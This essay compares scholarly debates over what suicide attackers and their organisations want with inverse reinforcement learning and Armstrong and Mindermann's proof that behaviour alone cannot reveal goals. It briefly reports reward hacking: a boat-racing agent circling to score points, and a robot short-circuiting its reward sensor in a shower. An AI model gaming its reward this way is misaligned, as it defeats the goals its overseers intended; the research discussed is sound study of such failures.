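# Inferring the goals of agents whose rationality is disputed: suicide attackers and value learning

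## The dispute over suicide attackers and the problem of inferring goals

A suicide attack is an act of violence in which the attacker deliberately dies by the same means used to kill or destroy, most often explosives worn on the body or packed into a vehicle. Militant groups have used the method in its modern form since the early 1980s, and scholars have disagreed for almost as long about what the attackers, and the groups that send them, are trying to achieve. Some see a political strategy, while others see a strategy that keeps failing and is therefore a mistake. Still others see loyalty to comrades, devotion to something sacred, or a wish to die that preceded any cause. These scholars study much the same attacks but disagree about how to infer the goal behind an act. Artificial intelligence researchers who want machines to learn what people value by watching what they do have met the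 same difficulty and described it mathematically.

A bombing on 2 August 2026 in Kabal, a town in Pakistan's Swat Valley, illustrates how hard it can be to identify even an attacker's intended target. Reuters' *Suspected suicide bombing at police station kills 17 in Pakistan, officials say* (2026) placed the explosion outside a police station. AsiaOne's *A suicide bomber strikes an antimilitant rally in northwestern Pakistan* (2026) described an attack on demonstrators who had gathered near that station to protest against militants. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different goals. An attack on the police looks like war against the state, while an attack on the rally looks like a warning to civilians who turn against the militants. Neither interpretation explains what the bomber personally hoped to gain.

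### What counts as a suicide attack, and how many there have been

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), the political scientist Robert Pape set out a narrow and a broad definition of suicide terrorism. The narrow one covers only attackers who kill themselves. The broad one adds attackers who fully expect other people to kill them, such as Baruch Goldstein, who shot Palestinians in Hebron in 1994 until he was killed. Goldstein had no escape plan and had left a farewell note for his family. Pape used the narrow definition, partly because few cases offer clear evidence of what the attacker expected.

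Crenshaw (2007), in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*, a review of thirteen books, found no shared definition of suicide terrorism among them. Mia Bloom requires that the attack can succeed only if the attacker dies, while Ami Pedahzur requires only that the chance of returning alive be close to zero. Diego Gambetta excludes anyone whom the organisers deceived or blackmailed. Two deaths that Crenshaw mentions show why this last condition matters, since they are very weak evidence of what the dead wanted. In October 2005 a hotel guard in Baghdad saw a bomber at the wheel of a cement mixer with his hands cuffed to it. In 1996 a teenage recruit of the PKK, the Kurdish militant group in Turkey, blew herself up after watching another young woman die for refusing to volunteer.

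Expectation and willingness are states of mind, and Crenshaw asks how an outsider can know them. Researchers who build a dataset of suicide attacks therefore make some judgements about intention before they start the analysis, and their counts differ as a result. For the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army in Sri Lanka, Pape listed 75 attacks up to 2001, and Pedahzur listed more than 170 up to 2003.

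The long-term rise in suicide attacks is still clear enough. Pape found that they multiplied while the total number of terrorist incidents fell from 666 in 1987 to 348 in 2001. Suicide attacks in the Iraq war then far outnumbered those in earlier campaigns. Crenshaw cites a list of 443 in Iraq in just under three years, compared with fewer than 200 in the Palestinian campaign from 1993 to 2006. The Washington Times (2006) reported a US State Department count of 360 suicide bombings in 2005 alone. According to the CORGIS Dataset Project, the University of Chicago's database held 4,814 attacks in more than 40 countries by September 2015.

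Suicide attacks peaked in the mid-2010s. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) counted 592 attacks in 2014, according to its *Suicide Attacks in 2015*. It also found that 2016 was the deadliest year recorded until then, with more than 5,650 dead, as reported in Security Magazine's *Global Suicide Terrorism Hits Record High in 2016* (2017). By 2017 the number of attacks had fallen to its lowest since 2013, according to Mendelboim and Schweitzer's *Report on Suicide Attacks in 2017* (2018). For the years since, Mahmut Cengiz's *The Global Trajectory of Suicide Terrorism*, published in HSToday, gives a data series from the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center. The series can be checked against INSS's *Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2021* for 2020 and 2021, and against *Average civilian casualties per suicide bombing globally rose 56% in 2021*, by the charity Action on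 Armed Violence (AOAV), for 2021.

| Period | Suicide attacks worldwide | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 31 | Pape |
| 1990s | 104 | Pape |
| 2000–2001 | 53 | Pape |
| 2005 | 360 | The Washington Times |
| 2014 | 592 | INSS |
| 2015 | 452 | INSS |
| 2016 | 469 | Security Magazine |
| 2017 | 348 | Mendelboim and Schweitzer |
| 2018 | 306 | HSToday |
| 2019 | 245 | HSToday |
| 2020 | 121 or 127 | HSToday; INSS |
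| 2021 | 104, 74 or 61 | HSToday; INSS; AOAV |
| 2022 | 98 | HSToday |
| 2023 | 100 | HSToday |
| 2024 | 55 | HSToday |

The three figures for 2021 show how much the count depends on the counting rules. INSS requires two independent sources for each event and counts a coordinated attack on several adjacent targets as one event. CPOST's *The Database on Suicide Attacks (DSAT)* explains that the Chicago team also requires two independent sources. Counts from different compilers are therefore not strictly comparable, though every series that covers the years after 2016 shows a decline.

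Pakistan is a partial exception. The Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies counted 29 suicide attacks there in 2023 and 17 in 2024 (The News, *Suicide attacks drop in Pakistan despite rise in overall militant violence*), then 26 in 2025 (Northeast Herald, *Suicide bombings and US weapons push Pakistan into its deadliest year*). According to the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, deaths from terrorism of all kinds fell by 28 per cent worldwide in 2025, but in Pakistan they reached their highest level since 2013.

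Even the decline in suicide attacks has rival explanations, which bear on what the groups wanted. Pape (2023), in *U.S. Restraint and the Sharp Decline of Suicide Attacks Around the World*, credits the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which fits his view that the attacks aim to drive out foreign forces. The INSS analysts also mention Western withdrawals, but they add the military defeat of the Islamic State, which would have reduced attacks whatever the group wanted. Cengiz points to the use of drones, rockets and mortars. If a group stops using human bombers once it has machines that can do the same job, the attacker's death was probably never the goal, at least for the people who chose the weapon. The INSS analysts, however, doubt that jihadist groups will abandon the tactic entirely, because it has religious and organisational value for them.

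### The main positions

The earliest researchers looked for a type of person who becomes a suicide attacker. Pape recalls that specialists in the 1980s described the typical attacker as an uneducated, unemployed, socially isolated single man in his late teens or early twenties. This profile proved wrong as cases accumulated, because attackers also included women, married people and university graduates, and their ages ranged from 13 to 47.

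Strategic choice replaced it as the leading account. Martha Crenshaw had already argued in 1981 that terrorism is best understood by the function it serves for the group that uses it. Pape applied the idea to suicide attacks. He argued that weak groups use them to hurt a stronger democratic state until it gives up territory, and he read the record of attacks from 1980 to 2001 as confirmation. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter reached a related conclusion with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. They argued that violence sends hard-to-fake signals about a group's strength and resolve, or wrecks a peace that the group dislikes.

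Max Abrahms named this family of views the strategic model. *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) defines it as the view that people turn to terrorism when they expect a greater net political benefit from it than from other forms of protest. Abrahms rejects the model, arguing that terrorists are rational but mostly want close emotional ties with fellow members. This idea doesn't fit suicide attackers well, since dying ends those ties. It better explains the many members who never die in an attack, or an attacker who goes through with it because backing out would betray friends.

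Scott Atran and Jeremy Ginges, who study moral commitment through experiments and interviews, give sacred values the central role in explaining suicide attacks. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or comfort, and people who hold one may fight for it with little regard for their chances of success. The historian Martin Kramer takes a similar view. In *Suicide Terrorism*, he argues against Pape that secular groups took up suicide attacks only after Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, had reworked the Islamic idea of martyrdom to permit them. Pape can answer that, by his count, the Tamil Tigers, whose recruits were mostly Hindu and whose ideology was partly Marxist, carried out more of the attacks up to 2001 than any other group. That is compatible with Kramer's claim, which is about how the practice began.

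The criminologist Adam Lankford holds that many suicide attackers were suicidal in the ordinary sense. In his view, they already suffered from depression, shame or trauma, and the cause offered them a death that neighbours would honour instead of condemn. Ariel Merari, an Israeli psychologist who tested would-be bombers in prison, partly agrees. He found suicidal tendencies in some of them, though not in most, and thinks the organisation plays a large part in bringing a volunteer to the point of attack.

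### Whose goal is it?

Several of these positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because they concern the goals of different people or groups. Crenshaw sorts the literature by three questions: why organisations think the attacks are effective, why communities support them, and why individuals carry them out.

Pape says explicitly that many attackers may be irrational or fanatical, but that the leaders who recruit and direct them are not. A leader who wants an army to withdraw needs someone willing to carry the bomb, and it makes little difference to the plan whether that person wants paradise, revenge, a stipend for the family or an end to despair. So a well-timed and well-aimed campaign is evidence about the people who planned it, but almost none about the bomber's motives. Likewise, if Lankford proved that most bombers were clinically depressed, that would not weaken Pape's argument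 about their commanders.

Crenshaw takes an unusually clear example from the sociologist Farhad Khosrokhavar's work on the Iran–Iraq war. In the 1980s Iran sent tens of thousands of untrained youths in human waves to clear minefields and charge Iraqi lines. These missions carried a high risk of death but do not meet the narrow definition of a suicide attack. The state wanted to clear the mines and break through the lines. Some of the youths saw themselves as martyrs. Others saw the charge as a very dangerous gamble that gave survivors a good chance of a better social and economic position. An observer on the battlefield would have seen the same behavior from all of them.

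Supporters add another set of aims. Pape thinks that they often share the organisation's political goal, and that the militants are the members of their society most optimistic about violence. Yet Pape also says that suicide attacks reduce a group's support among moderates, so a community can want foreign troops to withdraw and still be appalled by the attacks. Bloom, whom Pape cites on rivalry between groups, has argued that they sometimes use such violence to gain an advantage over rivals in their own movement. In that case the real audience is at home, even if the group's public statement makes demands of the enemy.

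Some of the disagreement remains after this sorting. Pape attributes the political calculation to leadership groups. Abrahms defines the strategic model in terms of individuals who "resort to terrorism", and he tests it against the behaviour of both organisations and their members. Evidence that ordinary members join for companionship would therefore count against the model as Abrahms defines it, but would barely affect Pape's version.

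### Two meanings of "rational"

The word "rational" is itself confusing because it has more than one sense. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which depends on whether the agent achieves its goals, from procedural rationality, which depends on how the agent reached its decision, so a procedurally rational choice can still end badly.

Suppose a militant group's leaders study the 1983 bombings in Lebanon, note that American and French troops left soon afterwards, and conclude that the same method will work against a government defending its own capital. They have weighed evidence, but their conclusion may be quite wrong, since a state will give up a distant peacekeeping mission far more readily than its own territory. If so, they would be procedurally rational, or close to it, but substantively irrational. Pape argues partly for procedural rationality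 when he calls leaders' belief in the method "hardly unreasonable" given the concessions that followed some campaigns.

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) considered only results. He found that 28 groups had achieved their policy objectives 7 per cent of the time, and concluded that terrorism is not substantively rational. But measuring success requires first deciding what the goal was, and Abrahms used the groups' stated aims, assuming that these are generally a reliable guide to their real ones.

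Two years later he gave up that assumption. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, he took the groups' poor political record as a reason to think that political ends were never what mainly drove their members. The first article had accepted the groups' stated goals and concluded that they chose bad means, while the second attributed different goals to the members, under which their behaviour was rational. Both articles explain much the same behaviour, and a longer list of failed campaigns would fit either explanation.

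### Learning goals from behaviour

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to get machines to work out what people want, so that programmers need not write it all down. Written goals can easily fail to capture what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann cite an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to race but trained it to score points, and it never finished the course because it could score higher by crashing round in circles.

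Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the alternative in terms that fit people, groups and machines alike. The demonstrator is whoever the machine watches, whether a person, a group or another system. The demonstrator's policy is the full rule of its behaviour, which gives an action for every situation, including situations that have not yet come up. A reward function states the goal: it assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a higher number means that the demonstrator wants it more. Between the two stands the planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into the policy. All of the demonstrator's skill belongs to the planner, and so do its biases, false beliefs and lapses of attention. With *R* for the reward function, *p* for the planner and π for the policy, the relation is

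*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer sees behaviour, which is evidence about the policy π, and must infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Any planner and reward function that together produce π form a planner–reward pair, which is one complete explanation of the behaviour.

A commuter drives to work by the motorway every day although a side road is quicker. She may want to arrive early and not know about the side road, or she may know about it and like the motorway. The first explanation combines an ordinary goal with a faulty planner, and the second combines an unusual goal with a perfect planner. Abrahms's two articles differ in the same way. In 2006 he described groups with political goals and a planner that picks the wrong means, whereas in 2008 he described competent planners whose goal was fellowship.

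Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.) Inverse methods need an assumption about the planner. The simplest is that the demonstrator always picks the best action. Nobody does, so most researchers now assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator makes random mistakes but is more likely to choose better actions. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing action *a* is proportional to exp(β*V*(*a*)), where *V*(*a*) is the action's value to the demonstrator and β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses higher-value actions.

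With β equal to 1 and two options, a demonstrator who values one option 1 unit more than the other will pick it about 73 per cent of the time. If the gap is 3 units, the figure is about 95 per cent. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation, inferring a gap of about 3 units from a 95 per cent share of choices.

The method handles random errors well, because errors in different directions cancel out over many observations, but it handles errors that always point the same way badly. A gambler who only wants to win money may be so convinced that a certain slot machine is about to pay out that he chooses it 95 times in 100 over a machine with better odds. The formula then implies that he strongly prefers the worse odds. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic, and that repeated errors of this sort distort the inference. An observer who applied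 noisy rationality to a militant group that went on bombing for thirty years without winning a concession would conclude that the group did not care much about concessions. Abrahms reached roughly that conclusion in 2008, and it may be correct. But the observer would conclude the same about a group that cared only about concessions and had misjudged its enemy throughout.

Predicting what people do is enough for some purposes, but a machine that acts on someone's behalf also has to infer their goals. Suppose a man misses his pill every Tuesday, and the machine predicts this perfectly. If he forgets, a good assistant would remind him. If he skips it on purpose because the side effects ruin his one free evening, a reminder would be a nuisance, and it would be more useful to help him raise the matter with his doctor. The prediction is the same in both cases. Imitating him would be worse than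 useless, because the machine would leave out the pill too. Armstrong and Mindermann give further reasons to prefer a learned reward function: the machine may have to do better than the human, work in surroundings where it has no human behaviour to copy, or give people a goal they can inspect.

Governments that respond to suicide attacks are in a similar position. A forecast drawn from past attacks holds only while circumstances stay the same, and a new policy is meant to change them. Refusing all concessions makes sense if the attackers want political gains and would stop once they saw none coming, but it takes away nothing they value if they want the company of their comrades. To choose a policy, a government has to know what the attackers are trying to achieve, and more observation of the same kind may not settle that. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows the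 demonstrator's entire policy cannot tell from behaviour alone which planner–reward pair is the true one.

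## Proofs that behaviour alone does not reveal goals

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows exactly how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known this since the field began and mostly accept it, because much of the ambiguity is harmless and well-chosen observations can remove much of the rest. In a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Armstrong and Mindermann identified a worse kind of ambiguity, which arises when the observer does not know how rational the demonstrator is.

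### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

A reward function is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat Stuart Russell's 1998 point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function behind it.

Behaviour does not reveal goals partly because the units of reward are arbitrary. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four situations. Subtracting 1 from each number and dividing by 3 turns them into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that acts optimally behaves the same under either set, in every possible environment. Subtracting 1 lowers the reward equally whatever the agent does, and dividing by 3 is like counting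 in dollars instead of cents. No observer needs to resolve this, since both sets describe the same wants. A reward of zero everywhere is a harder problem, because an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Anything it does is therefore optimal, and no experiment can rule this explanation out.

Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward whenever the demonstrator moves from *s* to *s*′. Here γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the demonstrator scales down a reward for each step of delay. Along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the additions come to

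γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting point, which does not depend on what the demonstrator does next. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

The cancellation also works for a noisily rational demonstrator. Shaping changes the value of every action open in a situation by the same amount, so every exp(β*V*(*a*)) in the formula is multiplied by the same factor and the choice probabilities stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out the proof. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and later Cao and colleagues, proved the converse, that shaping is the only ambiguity left if the observer knows how noisy the demonstrator is. Kang explains that behaviour reveals which actions look better than others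 in the same situation, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to. An observer who sees a militant group seize a border town cannot tell from that alone whether the group values the town or the raids it can launch from there.

A demonstrator who makes random mistakes reveals more than one who never errs. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which reward functions remain possible in each case. A perfect optimiser reveals only which actions are best, so any reward function with the same best actions will fit. The error rate of a noisily rational demonstrator also shows how much worse the other actions are.

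A machine that only has to find the best policy in the same environment can use any reward function that fits the observed behaviour, because the same actions are optimal under all such functions. Using one of them in a new environment is riskier. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on where an action leads, a reward function that fits perfectly in the old environment can assign almost any value to actions that have different effects in the new one.

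The natural remedy is to watch the demonstrator in more environments. An observer learns little about whether a group would prefer talks to bombs until the group has a chance to negotiate. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover an optimal agent's reward function, up to the choice of units. Cao and colleagues showed that a noisily rational demonstrator's reward function can be recovered up to a constant by observing it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates.

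These results all assume that the observer already knows the planner, but nobody has that knowledge for human beings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They conclude that every model of the human planner will be wrong to some degree.

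### What changes when the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy π. The observer only has to split π into a planner and a reward function. Reward functions take values between −1 and 1, and a planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Their first theorem is that π is compatible with every reward function.

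**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

*Proof.* Let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann rightly call this proof trivial. They add that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An observer can therefore explain π by pairing any goal with a suitable planner, or almost any planner with a suitable goal.

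Ruling out planners that ignore the goal does not make the goal identifiable from behaviour. Consider a planner that acts perfectly for every reward function except *R*, and returns the observed policy π when given *R*. This planner responds to goals, yet it still pairs *R* with π. It seems implausible because it can competently pursue every goal except the one it has. But the observer has only seen it with one goal, so that judgement comes from the observer's assumptions about minds, not from the behaviour.

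Observing the demonstrator in more environments does not help either. An observer can treat the environment as part of the description of each situation. The policy is then a longer list of what the demonstrator does in each situation, and the same one-line proof applies.

Probability theory gives another view of the gap. A Bayesian observer, who updates degrees of belief as evidence comes in, needs to know how likely the policy would be if the demonstrator had reward function *R*. That likelihood is

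P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

with the sum running over all planners. The term P(*p*) is the observer's prior opinion about how rational the demonstrator is, and without it the likelihood has no value at all. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In their version, what the demonstrator does is the "is" and what the demonstrator wants is the "ought".

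### A group that always attacks

The theorem would matter less if the competing explanations were all absurd. A small invented case shows that several can be perfectly sensible.

Suppose a group repeatedly chooses between attacking and negotiating, and always attacks. Attacking wins a concession 10 per cent of the time, and negotiating wins one 30 per cent of the time. Attacking also brings the members fellowship, which negotiating does not. A concession is worth 1 to a group that wants concessions, and the fellowship of an attack is worth 1 to a group that wants fellowship.

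One explanation is that the group has a political goal and a bad planner. Its leaders want concessions and know the success rates of attacking and negotiating, but they always do what the founders did, which was to attack. Attacking wins them 0.1 concessions on average and negotiating would win 0.3, so they lose an average of 0.2 concessions at each decision.

Alternatively, the leaders may want concessions and reason well from a false belief. They think that attacks succeed half the time and talks 5 per cent of the time, so they attack. The real loss is still 0.2 per decision, although the leaders would estimate it at zero. Because the false belief counts as part of the planner, this explanation has the same reward function as the founders' rule.

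Economists who estimate preferences from people's choices must also infer beliefs, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Beliefs are themselves hard to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's world model, its picture of how its surroundings work, as only partly determined by behaviour.

The group may also want fellowship and plan perfectly well. Attacking is then worth 1 and negotiating nothing, and the loss is zero.

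Two further explanations are plausible and fit the behaviour. The group may want both concessions and fellowship. A faultless planner would then attack as long as a concession is worth less than five times as much as fellowship. If a concession is worth 4 and fellowship 1, for example, attacking is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and negotiating 1.2. Alternatively, the group may want to prevent a concession, perhaps because a settlement would leave it without a purpose. If each concession counts as −1, attacking is worth −0.1 and negotiating −0.3, so attacking is again better.

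| Explanation | Attacking | Negotiating | Loss per decision | What would lead the group to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political goal, bad planner (follows the founders) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A different way of making decisions |
| Political goal, false belief about the odds | 0.1 (believed 0.5) | 0.3 (believed 0.05) | 0.2 | Convincing evidence of the true odds |
| Fellowship goal, good planner | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fellowship worth more than 1 from peaceful activity |
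| Both goals, concession worth 4, good planner | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | Talks that succeed more than 35% of the time |
| Aim of preventing a concession, good planner | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | Talks that succeed less than 10% of the time |

These explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same data, but they call for different responses. A government that publishes the true success rates may persuade the leaders with the false belief, but the founders' heirs already know the figures and the fellowship-seekers would not care about them. Better prospects for talks would quickly change the mind of the group with both goals, but would give a group that fears a settlement more reason to attack.

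The losses in the table are in different units, and the behaviour doesn't determine how to convert a loss of 0.2 concessions into units of fellowship. This is the ordinary ambiguity of scale again, and it becomes a practical problem when someone wants to weigh one group's losses against another's.

Suppose the government now raises the success rate of talks to 60 per cent and convinces everyone that it has done so, but the group still attacks. This rules out the group with both goals, which would now get 2.4 from talks and 1.4 from an attack. It also rules out leaders whose only mistake was to overestimate the success rate of violence at 50 per cent. The political goal remains possible, because leaders who copy the founders would still attack. The experiment therefore eliminates some planner–reward pairs but no reward functions.

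### How much the observer stands to lose

An observer who cannot identify the goal might still hope to do tolerably well, whatever the goal is, by acting cautiously. Regret, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, measures how well this can work. Here Armstrong and Mindermann rely on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be false.

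In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any true reward function and any distortion are possible, the robot cannot tell whether that reading is false or whether the shower really is good and the reading for baking cakes is wrong. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy. For Armstrong and Mindermann, the demonstrator's behaviour corresponds to the distorted signal, because it is a distorted version of what a perfect planner would do.

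The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Under some reward function *R*, let the best policy earn *M* in total and the worst policy earn *m*, and let the observer's chosen policy earn *G*. Its regret is *M* − *G*. Now reverse every sign. Under −*R* the best total is −*m*, the chosen policy earns −*G*, and its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to

(*M* − *G*) + (*G* − *m*) = *M* − *m*,

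so at least one of them is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. Choosing *R* to make the gap between best and worst as large as possible gives the theorem. By Theorem 1 both *R* and −*R* fit whatever the demonstrator did, so behaviour cannot exclude the bad case.

The group that always attacks is a small example of this. Suppose a mediator has to choose between negotiating and attacking on the group's behalf, and knows only that the group wants either to gain concessions or to prevent them. Negotiating loses the group nothing if it wants concessions and 0.2 if it wants to prevent them, and attacking does the reverse. Tossing a coin each time loses 0.1 on average in both cases, which is half of the 0.2 at stake, and no other policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, either of which might be the valuable one.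 No policy there can do better than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

An observer who commits to one interpretation risks more than half of the maximum possible loss. The policy that maximises −*R* also minimises *R*, so a machine that gets the sign wrong and then optimises perfectly will do as much damage as possible. But the theorem concerns the worst case over every conceivable reward function, and it does not show that large losses are likely. An observer with good grounds for thinking −*R* improbable can expect to do much better, though those grounds have to come from something other than the behaviour.

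### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face a similar problem, because infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements. They follow Occam's razor and prefer a simple curve. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is their argument that an observer of behaviour cannot solve the problem in the same way, by preferring the simplest planner–reward pair.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits has to contain practically all of them. A simplicity prior gives more initial weight to explanations with shorter programs, and in the standard version each extra bit of length halves the weight.

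Three explanations that nobody would take seriously turn out to be very short. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate pairs.

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward.** This planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, and the reward is zero everywhere. The demonstrator wants nothing and simply behaves as it does.
- **The greedy planner with a reward for whatever the demonstrator does.** The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function *R*<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so the greedy planner reproduces π.
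- **The negation of the greedy pair.** For any planner *p*, define −*p* by the rule −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The anti-greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest reward. Give it −*R*<sub>π</sub>, which assigns −1 to whatever the demonstrator does, and the two minus signs cancel to produce π again.

The demonstrator never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, while under the negated pair every action is a mistake and it loses 1 at every step. An observer wants an explanation that distinguishes good decisions from bad ones, and none of these pairs provides that.

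The argument that these pairs are among the simplest takes four steps. The figure of 1,000 bits is only for illustration.

1. Take the simplest pair (*p*, *R*) that fits the policy, and suppose that the shortest program for it is 1,000 bits long.
2. Applying *p* to *R* gives π. One short extra instruction does this, so a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits prints the whole policy.
3. A few more symbols turn π into a degenerate pair. "Return π whatever the reward", together with a zero, gives the indifferent pair. "Reward 1 for doing what π does, and take the highest reward" gives the greedy pair, and two minus signs turn that into its negation.
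4. If these additions never take more than *c* bits, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most 1,000 + *c*. No pair that fits lies below 1,000, so all three are within *c* bits of the minimum.

The size of *c* depends on the programming language. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the true explanation of a particular person's behaviour and every other explanation takes a billion symbols. The simplest explanation in that language would be the right one, but only because the designer had built it in. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a language as *c*-reasonable if the operations in the argument add no more than *c* bits, and they prove the result for such languages. It is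 a judgement that familiar languages are *c*-reasonable for some small *c*, but an easy one to accept, because finding the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and reversing a sign takes one symbol. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

The same reasoning gives a result that is harder to dismiss. If (*p*, *R*) fits the policy, so does (−*p*, −*R*), and in a *c*-reasonable language their complexities differ by at most *c*. This holds for every pair, including the one an informed and sensible judge would choose. Suppose a militant group really does want its territory back and pursues that aim with ordinary human competence. A nearly as simple explanation is that it dreads getting the territory back and is incompetent in exactly the way that makes it look as if it wanted to.

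Opposite goals can fit the same act even when the agent is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think, given the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that his hand is better. In this situation the two goals are exact opposites, and calling is rational under both. People could tell her goal from how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming a great deal about how she thinks, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

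The result about negatives has a weakness, since explanations of comparable complexity need not be equally complex. If the reversed explanation takes 10 bits more, the standard prior gives it about a thousandth of the weight, and an observer might accept odds of a thousand to one. But those 10 bits can depend on the choice of programming language. One language may have a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list and need extra symbols to find the smallest, while another does the reverse. The odds would then reflect a language designer's convenience, which is a poor reason to believe anything about what a person wants.

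Changing the measure of simplicity does not make the idea work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair near the minimum, since running it takes about as long as running the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy pair and its negation also stay near the minimum, provided that a planner can read the program that computes the reward. Measuring only the reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while measuring only the planner favours the other two. An observer could require the planner and reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three pairs but still allows an explanation that treats the demonstrator as indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

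### The conjecture about the sensible explanation

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs lie close to the minimum, but not that the sensible explanation lies far above them. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does. By "sensible" they mean a pair that agrees with human judgements about when people act rationally. They cannot state the conjecture precisely, because a precise definition of "sensible" would solve most of the original problem.

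Their main reason is that such a pair has to describe errors in great detail. In one well-known experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to include this effect at the right strength, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. It also has to include overconfidence, bad planning and hundreds of other biases, in every situation where each arises. One could calculate from the full pair how much a person loses by each decision, so the program has to contain all of that information.

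They also argue that the policy does not supply this information. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and in one person from day to day, so a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour would include facts about whoever is judging it. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple recipe that turns behaviour into preferences, and they have found none that others accept.

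The conjecture is that the sensible pair is more complex than the simplest pair, but these arguments show only that the sensible pair is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour works by computing what the person wants and then how the person goes wrong in pursuing it. That program would then contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which an observer builds from the policy, would be slightly longer. One reply is that the sensible pair has to yield both the behaviour and a verdict on every decision, whereas a program for the policy yields only the behaviour. This reply works unless some simple rule derives the verdicts from the behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule, which is evidence that none exists but not proof.

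Physics is a useful test of whether the argument goes too far. Physicists explain events by a starting state and a set of laws. They could instead assume an empty starting state and a single "law" that lists everything that happens, which looks much like the indifferent planner. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But the cases differ, because a physicist who knew what would happen under all conditions, including those that never arise, would have little left to ask. An observer who knows a person's whole policy still has to decide which parts of their behaviour to help with and which to correct.

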